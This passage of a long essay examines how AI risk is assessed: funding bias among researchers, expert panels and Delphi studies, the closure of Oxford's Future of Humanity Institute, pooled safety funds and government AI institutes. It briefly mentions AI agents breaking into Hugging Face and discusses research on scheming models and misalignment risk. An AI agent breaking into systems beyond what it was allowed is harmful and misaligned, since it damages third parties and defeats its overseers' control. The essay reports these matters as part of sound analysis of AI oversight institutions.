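This is fairly weak evidence, however. Only 23% of respondents worked in industry or government. If they answered the question at the same rate as everyone else, about 855 of them answered, and 3.4% of those is 29 people. The true share among such researchers could easily be from 2.2% to 4.6%, so the survey might miss a moderate difference. Many of the academics presumably had company ties too, which would also make a difference harder to detect.

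The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the answers were sorted. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%). Some answers may fall into more than one category, but as many as 10% could concern existential risk or one of these related topics.

A person's biggest worry also isn't the same as their estimate of a risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median in one version of the AI Impacts question, could reasonably worry more about misuse, which is already happening. The survey is old for this field, too, since it took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

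Some other answers did differ between sectors. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental harm, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations. Both differences suit their employers, but company researchers also worried more about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), which is less convenient for them. People who think the risks are overblown may be more willing to take a job at an AI company, so none of these differences shows that the job changed anyone's mind.

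The survey can't show whether funding affects what gets published, because respondents don't need a manager's approval to tell UCL what worries them, whereas a company's lawyers may read a paper before it appears. An employee could name misuse as her greatest fear in the survey but leave an example of it out of her paper because the lawyers object or she expects them to. Tom Cunningham's reported complaint about OpenAI was about what his team could publish, not what it believed. In Oostrom's study, drug companies could influence the published evidence by choosing which trials to publish, without changing any researcher's opinion.

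### A more decisive test

A better test would give assessors the same evidence and assign their funders at random. Organisers could send AI researchers identical records of a model's behaviour, with some known problems hidden among them. Half of the researchers would believe that the model's developer was paying, and half that a neutral fund was. Judges who didn't know who had paid would then compare the reports. The organisers would collect every report, so none could go missing, and they could use the hidden problems to measure which group was more accurate. Huss and colleagues had no known answers to check reports against in this way.

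The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of independent assessors would call the model safe, compared with 63% of company-funded assessors, which is roughly the effect in the 2020 medical review. If each person gave one verdict, the organisers would need about 230 assessors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each assessor judged several models.

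Field studies in forensic psychology have found a similar pattern, in which expert witnesses tend to favour the side that hires them. But *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that these studies can't show why, because lawyers might simply hire experts who already agree with them.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment that deceived 108 psychologists and psychiatrists about who had hired them. Some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all of them received the same four offenders' files and used the same two standard risk assessments. Those who thought the prosecution was paying tended to score the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought the defence was paying, though not everyone did this. Murrie, one of the researchers, says in the Association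 for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in this work try to be objective.

Money may not be the only thing that biases what researchers report. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that experts come to feel part of a team, and then emphasise the evidence that supports it. An evaluator embedded in an AI company could develop the same loyalty even if the company paid them nothing. In court, the other side can hire its own expert, but there is often no opposing expert to challenge an AI company's evaluator.

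In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar question with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. For 233 of them, a lottery chose the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and independent agencies rechecked a random sample of the reports. In the second year, these auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Auditors working under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

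Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of who paid from the effects of the checks and the bonus. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to recheck than an estimate of whether an AI model will one day deceive its developers.

No one appears to have run a version of either experiment in AI research yet. Recruiting enough qualified assessors would be hard because the field is small, and people who know each other would soon tell each other who was paying them. Organisers might do better to recruit scientists from neighbouring fields and give them the early records of a model whose faults were discovered later. But most of those records belong to AI companies, which would have to agree to release them.

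## Whether multidisciplinary meetings and expert panels improve risk assessment

The usual remedy for one-sided judgement is to have experts from different fields and employers assess the risks as a group. This can help if the organisers choose the group well and collect its members' opinions carefully. Otherwise, the meeting may only make their existing opinion look more authoritative.

### What a mixed group can correct

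The annual conservation scans grew out of a failure to anticipate the effects of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce them, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed the environmental damage, which became apparent only much later. Few conservationists followed energy policy, and a panel that included an energy policy specialist might have raised the issue in time.

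Wintle and colleagues advise organisers to recruit people who think differently from one another, and suggest demographic variety as a rough guide. This is hard in practice. After ten annual scans, Sutherland and Ockendon still had trouble finding people who understood a wide range of new technologies. Money was less of an obstacle, since the exercise cost at most £9,000 a year, though that figure presumably excludes most of the panellists' time.

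A mixed panel also lets outsiders challenge what a company's staff say. For frontier AI, this works only if the outsiders know enough about the company's systems, and the best-informed outsider may be an engineer at a rival company.

People from different fields may also use the same term for different things, as they do with "horizon scanning". According to *Trouble on the horizon*, a horizon scan should look for emerging issues and shouldn't try to anticipate particular invasive species. But Sutherland and Ockendon say the best issues are specific, and they give the spread of invasive lionfish in the Atlantic as an example. A panel with members from both sides would have to agree on how specific an issue should be before it could score any.

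### Rank, agreement and the guest list

Meetings can also introduce errors that the members wouldn't have made alone. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some accident. The most senior privately thinks it is 1% and the other nine average 11%, so the group's average is 10%. The senior expert speaks first, and each of the others moves halfway to 1%. The average falls to 5.5%. The estimates are also closer together, so the group looks more certain, although its members have learned only what the senior expert thinks.

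Anonymous scoring reduces this problem. Wintle and colleagues report that the Delphi method has produced better forecasts and group judgements than traditional meetings. They have also noticed that panellists asked to find new issues tend to choose important ones that everybody already knows. They suggest asking each panellist which issues they had heard of before, so that the organisers can remove the familiar ones.

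An average can also hide disagreement within a panel. If half the panellists put a risk at 2% and the other half at 38%, the average is 20%, a figure no panellist gave. Wintle and colleagues recommend measuring how far panellists agree, for instance with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement on the ranking) to 1 (identical rankings).

However, no scoring method can account for the opinions of people who weren't invited. A sponsor who wants a reassuring answer doesn't have to pressure anyone, because it can invite people who already think the risk is low. This is industrial selection applied to panels, and a donor who wants an alarming answer can do the same.

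### The AAAI panel of 2009

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American professional body, convened a panel of about 20 leading AI researchers to discuss the social effects of their work. One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether AI might improve very rapidly or escape human control. Its members reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would design ever better successors, and about large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention back to nearer problems. However, they agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems.

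Beckstead and Ord think the panel did some useful work, but they object to how it reached its conclusion. No one at the meeting represented the researchers and members of the public who were worried. The panel gave no reasons for its scepticism, and instead used language that associated the worries with non-experts and science fiction. Beckstead and Ord doubt that anyone has real expertise in the long-term future of AI, so they think a lack of expertise is a poor reason to dismiss people's worries about it.

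They also suspect that the panel misreported opinion in its field. By 2014 Stuart Russell, whose textbook is the most widely used in the field, was publicly discussing AI as a possible existential risk.

The panel's most serious fault was probably that it didn't give its reasons. It may have expected slow progress, or thought that people could always switch a machine off. If it had said which, later readers could have checked whether the reason still held. The members' shared profession also gave them a conflict of interest, since public alarm about AI could have hurt their funding and reputations. That was a good reason to invite a few people without that conflict, although it doesn't show that the members were biased, and most AI experts at the time would have had it too.

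### The survey of 2012

Beckstead and Ord compare the panel with a 2012 survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom only 29 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

They also asked what such machines would mean for humanity. Respondents gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one on balance, 19% to a more or less neutral one, 13% to a bad one on balance and 8% to an extremely bad one, described in the question as an existential catastrophe.

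Beckstead and Ord warn against taking these numbers at face value because the response rate was low and predictions about AI have a mixed record. The numbers also reflect respondents' personal confidence rather than an objective chance.

Beckstead and Ord present the figures for the five outcomes as the median respondent's answers, but the figures add up to exactly 100%, which medians of separate questions rarely do. They may be averages instead. If so, and if all 71 people who didn't reply would have put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for the whole group would still be about 2.3%, which is high for an existential catastrophe.

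The survey and the panel contradict each other less than they seem to, because a group that put the chance of catastrophe at 8% could honestly call it unlikely. Whether 8% is reassuring depends on what is at stake. Readers of the panel's summary couldn't tell whether "low likelihood" meant 8% or one in a million, so panels should publish numbers, even rough ones.

### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and Singapore

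Later meetings included the people the AAAI panel had left out. The Future of Life Institute, the Californian non-profit that Tuna and Moskovitz supported in about 2015, organised one in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and another at Asilomar, California, two years later. Both brought together AI researchers, company leaders and people worried about extreme risks. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, attended both. After Puerto Rico, the institute published an open letter on research priorities, and Musk pledged $10 million for research grants. The Asilomar meeting produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who voted on it.

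The institute had a stake too, because it exists to reduce extreme risks. It invited a broader range of people than the AAAI did, but it already took the danger seriously when it chose them. Under the 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of the voters could block any principle. The result was a list that both company leaders and their critics could accept. This is useful for cooperation, but outsiders can learn little from it about where the two sides disagree.

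The meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025 was larger, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published 12 days later. A planning committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark (a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute), wrote a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments. Singapore's government was closely involved, and two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for its Infocomm Media Development Authority.

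The contributors included 11 people from six large AI developers: four from Google DeepMind, two each from OpenAI and Microsoft, and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Others came from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Redwood Research, several governments' AI safety institutes, Chinese universities and the campaign group ControlAI. No single discipline or employer seems to have dominated the group. All contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

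They also included a glossary, which they present as a record of how they use words, without claiming that their definitions are better than anyone else's. To show why definitions matter, they note that a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons falls under a different heading depending on whether one counts it as part of the AI system.

The list covers technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, but not research on AI policy. It highlights "areas of mutual interest", research that competing developers would gladly share, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Focusing on these areas is a sensible way to get rivals to cooperate. But some important questions about risk, such as whether companies are moving too fast to test their models properly, are partly about policy and might embarrass a developer.

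Nothing in the document suggests that company staff asked for these limits. They made up only about a tenth of the participants, so they could easily have lost a vote. But the writers were looking for points of broad consensus, and a small group can keep a point off such a list by objecting strongly.

### How the 2026 Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, collected opinions online and held no meeting. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries through invitations, recommendations and a public form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among them risk specialists at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics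 and national policymakers.

The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue that sorts 1,725 documented risks into groups. Apart from one question on their overall concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of assessors per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

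They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and take no further precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

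### What the experts expected

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by AI misalignment.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
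| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Above 5% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Precautions lowered the expected severity of every risk, but all 24 still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. That chance stayed above 10% for the three risks in the table, for environmental harm (12%), and for inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert said that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so technical safeguards alone would do little to stop power from concentrating.

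The order of the top five means very little because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

The experts also chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8% choosing it, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. After three rounds of feedback, the panel still had no shared view of which danger mattered most.

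### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. In the median answers, AI users and people affected by AI decisions were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but the people affected had only minimal to moderate responsibility. General-purpose AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were moderately to highly vulnerable, and highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were also highly responsible.

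This gap is normal in itself. Airline passengers are the most exposed to a crash, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. But Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation, binding standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a strong reason to act, whereas similar rules for AI are new or don't exist. Beckstead and Ord had already argued that a few companies bear the cost of safety rules while everyone else benefits. Saeri and colleagues add a large panel's description of who would bear the harm.

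The panel agreed most at the ends of the scale. It reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings and only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The scale itself may explain part of this pattern, because someone who thinks "extremely" is too weak still has to choose it.

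Deciding who ought to prevent a harm is also partly a moral and legal question, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. AI experts can find out who is likely to be hurt, but they have no special authority on moral and legal questions, even when most of them agree.

The panel rated infrastructure providers, such as a company that supplies the computers for a dangerous model, as among the least vulnerable groups and gave them comparatively little responsibility. Someone who thinks a supplier should be held responsible for what its customers do would disagree, and more data wouldn't change their mind.

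### How much weight the probabilities can bear

"Catastrophe" covers a wide range of events in this study. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. If an expert added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud costing slightly more than $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe. That would be a serious problem, but not what most readers imagine when they see "catastrophe" next to "weapons". The revised scale also had no level for a loss of $50 billion.

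The probabilities are averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. If 80 out of 100 experts put a risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 80%, the average is 20%, four times what most of them think. The 95% intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated the average, not how widely opinions varied.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a danger may also overrate it, and that some of them had volunteered for the study. But the results include a case that goes the other way. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns but only 20th for severity when the people who claimed expertise in it did the rating.

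Forecasters with a good record tend to give much lower odds of extreme events than subject experts do. Earlier forecasting tournaments estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. But their definition required about 800 million deaths rather than one million, which may explain much of the difference.

One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, didn't fit the method. The scale measured harm to people and institutions but not to AI systems or animals, and experts couldn't agree on whose harm they were supposed to rate. The team left this risk out of its main figures and warned readers not to treat its low score as a judgement that it doesn't matter.

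Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. A bank uses AI and suffers from fraud committed with AI, so it could benefit from a finding that developers and governments should do most to prevent harm. Nothing in the study suggests the bank steered it towards that finding, and a bank is probably a better sponsor for this work than an AI company. But reviewing the design gave the bank a chance to influence the questions.

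Saeri and colleagues treat anonymity as a guard against the experts' own interests. Anonymity protects a company employee who rates a risk higher than her employer would like, but it doesn't stop her from slanting her answer to help her employer. It may even make that easier, since nobody can ask her to defend her answer. The team also reports only aggregate answers, so readers can't see whether company staff gave lower numbers than everyone else.

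A large panel is better protected against a few members who deliberately understate a risk. If six people each report 0% instead of an honest 20%, they lower the average of 163 experts by about 0.7 percentage points. In a group of 34, the smallest in the study, they lower it by about 3.5 points.

The panel also overlapped with earlier ones. At least five of the study's co-authors, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre and Stephen Casper of MIT, had contributed to the Singapore list. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two groups weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

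### How past scans turned out

Few people have checked whether expert panels were right. The best-known check is *Ten Years On*, the review of the 2009 conservation scan. The scan's organisers read up on each topic, counted mentions in scientific papers and the news, and held another round of Delphi-style scoring. They judged that 11 of the 15 topics (73%) had at least moderate effects.

Later accounts make this sound slightly better than it was. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* describes the six topics with moderate effects as having "increased in importance". Sutherland and Ockendon write that almost all the issues had become more important, but the other four had not. The exaggeration comes from people with a stake in horizon scanning. The organisers also reviewed their own scan, which isn't ideal when the final step is a matter of judgement.

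Even taken at face value, 73% is hard to interpret because there is nothing to compare it with. Nobody has published a list of 15 topics that one well-read conservationist would have chosen in 2009. The scan may also have raised its own score, since drawing attention to microplastics probably encouraged some of the papers and news stories that the reviewers later counted.

The review also left out the issues the scan had missed. Counting those requires starting with the issues that actually arose and checking whether the scan had identified them.

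Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) tested the accuracy of predictions by the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave the health service early warning of new medical technologies. They evaluated the predictions as they would a diagnostic test, comparing them with experts' opinions three to five years later. The centre had correctly predicted 71% of the technologies that the experts judged to have had an impact.

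That figure doesn't count false alarms, so a centre that predicted an impact for everything would score 100%. Suppose seven out of 100 new treatments have an impact, and a centre predicts five of them, or 71%. If it also wrongly predicts an impact for 20 of the other 93, only one in five of its positive predictions is right. Simpson and colleagues also measured this aspect of the centre's accuracy, though they admit that expert opinion was an imperfect standard to judge it by.

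Such a check is easier in medicine than in AI. New drugs and devices go through trials and licensing, so researchers have a list of candidates to review. AI has incident reports, but companies hold many of the details, and the reports don't include dangers that haven't yet caused an incident.

Broad categories make the problem worse. The 2009 conservation panel named specific issues such as microplastics and changes in denitrifying bacteria, and it was wrong about the bacteria. By contrast, almost any AI disaster would fit one of the Delphi study's 24 risks. The break-in at Hugging Face happened after the survey and would count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability or both, but that would not mean the panel had predicted it.

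The study's probabilities are easier to check because they have numbers and a deadline. Adding up the probabilities for all 24 risks gives the average number of catastrophes the panel expected, which is at least two under business as usual and at least 1.5 with pragmatic mitigations. Adding them is valid even if the risks are linked, though a single event could count as more than one catastrophe. If none has happened by September 2030, the estimates would look too high, and the next panel should lower its own. The panel could still have been right, since linked risks could easily mean a fair chance of no catastrophes and a smaller chance of several.

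## Which institutions could support independent research

Someone will have to check the Delphi panel's forecasts in 2030, and it may take longer to find out whether other early warnings were right. This research needs organisations that last for years and can keep working even when they annoy the companies and governments they depend on. To compare possible designs, it helps to ask who pays, who appoints the researchers, who grants access to models and data, and who can block publication.

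### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A university seems well suited to independent research, since academics can usually choose their subjects and publish what they find. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers wrote the 2014 policy brief on unprecedented risks, had much of that freedom and eventually plenty of money, but it still closed in April 2024.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who was paying for a school of research on the future. The institute's role was to look ahead for long-term issues, while the school's other groups worked on more specific topics. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

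The institute was short of money at first. It had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Up to 2016, about a fifth of its funding came from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause a financial crisis. Sandberg thinks the research was useful but not a natural fit for the institute.

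The shortage ended after Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligent AI became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The institute grew to around 40 staff, but a large part of the second grant remained unspent. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its later hiring freezes.

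In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and fundraising. Researchers left and the institute couldn't easily replace them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted by 404 Media, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Staff had once needed to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, and they jokingly named that amount of work "the Oxford".

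The delays also affected work on an emergency. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a forecasting project that one of the institute's researchers, Jan Kulveit, led during the first wave of Covid-19. Kulveit wanted to expand it to cover the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the university would have found it too difficult to accept a grant for hiring outside software engineers.

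Oxford has said little about why it closed the institute. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says he was told that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the decision had been influenced by an email containing racist remarks that he sent in 1996 and apologised for when it resurfaced in 2023. He says the university told him it had not, and Oxford hasn't contradicted him.

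The institute was hard to manage, as some people who worked there have said. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before moving to the Cambridge centre, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits the institute neglected university politics.

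The institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. The staff wanted less paperwork, but the university had a donor telling it how to run one of its departments. A university that gives in to such a request is less able to protect its researchers from the next donor, who may want something worse.

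The institute closed far more because of administration than lack of money. There is also no sign that Oxford objected to its conclusions about AI. But this account comes mostly from the institute's side. The head of the faculty declined to comment, and Ough's magazine receives money from the same donor. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about the future, was part of the same faculty and stayed open longer. Ough describes it as less zany and closer to ordinary academic work. Universities may be able to host this research when it looks like conventional scholarship, but a search for dangers that no discipline has yet recognised often won't look like that.

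The institute's researchers also lacked job security, one of the main protections that universities offer. Because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, Bostrom hired people for two or three years at a time and renewed roughly 30% of them. Sandberg thinks this let the institute take chances on unusual people. It also meant that the faculty could shrink the institute by waiting for contracts to run out. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. Money for administrators could also help, since the faculty was trying to manage an institute bigger than itself.

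### Speed and criticism outside universities

Some researchers have left universities to avoid these problems. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, became an independent organisation in 2021. Companies and non-profits now also do much of the technical work on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field has gained speed by leaving academia but lost much of the criticism that outsiders used to provide.

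Non-profits can work faster than universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compares three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere. A warning about a model is much less useful if it arrives after the company has replaced that model. Non-profits can also hire researchers without an academic department's approval.

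But many safety researchers now write mainly for one another. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some who work outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) keep rediscovering existing methods.

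Misreading evidence would be a more serious problem than wasting time reinventing a method. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming AI to attempts 50 years ago to show that apes could use language. It warns that researchers who worry about AI may read too much into a model's odd behaviour, especially when a small, close-knit group writes most of the studies. If everyone who checks a result already expects a model to scheme, they may not consider whether it misunderstood the instructions.

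Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A researcher who disagrees with its view of AI's dangers can publish freely, but may have few other places to apply for a grant.

Returning to ordinary peer review would solve less than it seems. Reviewing is unpaid, and some overworked academics now have ChatGPT do it, often enough that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Krueger also says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Reviewers who see the field that way are unlikely to spot which of its warnings deserve attention.

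A non-profit could avoid delaying a report by publishing it first and then paying sceptics from other fields to criticise it. Four reviewers at $5,000 each would cost $20,000, which an evaluator of METR's size could easily afford. Someone else would have to choose the reviewers, because the evaluator could pick people who already agreed with it.

### A fund with several donors

A pooled fund combines money from several donors and has one organisation choose the projects. This can reduce each donor's influence over the researchers it funds. The largest example in this field is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

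By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies with a direct stake in AI: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

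OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that this money doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more already-vetted projects.

Applicants to the Alignment Project first submit a short proposal. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks developing it with an expert "research sponsor", and a panel that excludes the sponsor assesses the result. These steps form a reasonable barrier between a company and its critics, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* adds that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions.

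OpenAI's statement could still be true, because the guidance dates from before it joined and its money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. But Anthropic was one of the original funders, so the rules allowed it to score proposals. There is no public evidence that it used its scores to keep out a critic. A fund that wants a clear separation could stop letting funders score proposals, or publish each funder's scores.

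If OpenAI stays out of selection, as it says, it can't use the fund to reward researchers whose earlier work it liked, which is the simplest kind of industrial selection. Someone who has just published an embarrassing paper about ChatGPT can apply without impressing anyone at OpenAI.

The fund's scope still suits its company donors fairly well, because the fund pays for ways to prevent harm from misaligned AI, which are useful to developers. A study of whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules would probably fall outside that scope, as would a study of job losses. Applicants also have to promise clear objectives and "clear, tangible outputs", which is sensible for a public grant but favours tests over open-ended searches.

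Donors can also stop giving. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the fund would have supported about 12 fewer projects of average size. The people who run the fund may therefore be reluctant to back work that would upset a donor they hope will give again. The pressure is weaker than it would be on a researcher who relied on OpenAI alone, because the other donors supplied about four fifths of the money.

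Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the fund's expert advisers guide its direction and research focus. One of them is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) reports that this committee can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. His role at OpenAI is therefore to check the company's products, but it still gives him a professional stake in how people judge its safety work. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. The fund needn't exclude people with such ties, but it could keep them away from decisions that affect their companies.

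The payment rules can be a problem for organisations without reserves, because the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. Suppose a new charity wins £600,000 for a year's work and spends £50,000 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the work is done, the charity will have spent £100,000 before it receives anything. Oxford could easily cover that, but a group of four people with no reserves might have to turn the grant down unless the fund agreed to make one payment in advance, which the guidance allows in exceptional circumstances.

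The fund has also been unreliable for anyone planning a career. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The first round gave applicants only six weeks to submit their ideas, which favours people who already have a project ready.

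### Government institutes

A government can employ researchers directly and fund them without donations. The UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes itself as working like a startup within government. It also has priority access to leading models, and few universities can offer researchers anything comparable.

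That access depends on agreements with companies, as it does for METR. A government is harder to refuse than a charity, because it can legislate and it buys a lot of software. But its institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Political control is the bigger weakness. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, the government stressed that safer AI would raise public trust and help people adopt it. A ministry that wants people to adopt AI has an interest in reassuring results, although it would also suffer if it reassured people just before a disaster.

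In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is a case for narrowing its focus, since other regulators already deal with discrimination and a small institute can't study everything. But ministers were able to do this with one announcement, which is a serious limitation for a body meant to notice neglected dangers.

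The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced its AI Safety Institute. Such bodies have difficulty keeping their experts separate from the industry. For example, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 while remaining an adviser to CAISI.

He also sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Because of this conflict, he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at CAISI. The rule is strict and sensible, but it keeps one of the government's best-qualified people out of the work where the government most needs expertise. Preventing every such move would also have a drawback, because OpenAI's board would then lose an independent-minded critic.

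### The International AI Safety Report

No single government's institute can represent every country, and a country with large AI companies may be slow to warn about those companies. The International AI Safety Report was an attempt to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Britain commissioned it at a summit in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio led the writing, and representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations could comment and dissent.

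Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, reviewed the interim version for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and thought it was the most significant step so far towards a shared understanding of the risks. As chair, Bengio had full editorial control, so a government could object to a passage but couldn't remove it. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was too negative, and the report printed the dissent.

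This is an unusually strong protection against political editing, but it makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgment. Bengio's views on extreme risks are well known, and a different chair might have written a rather different report from the same evidence. The British government had also set the rules without asking the other countries.

Lack of access was a greater problem. The first edition relied on published sources and had no way to use companies' private data.

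### Why one international body may not be enough

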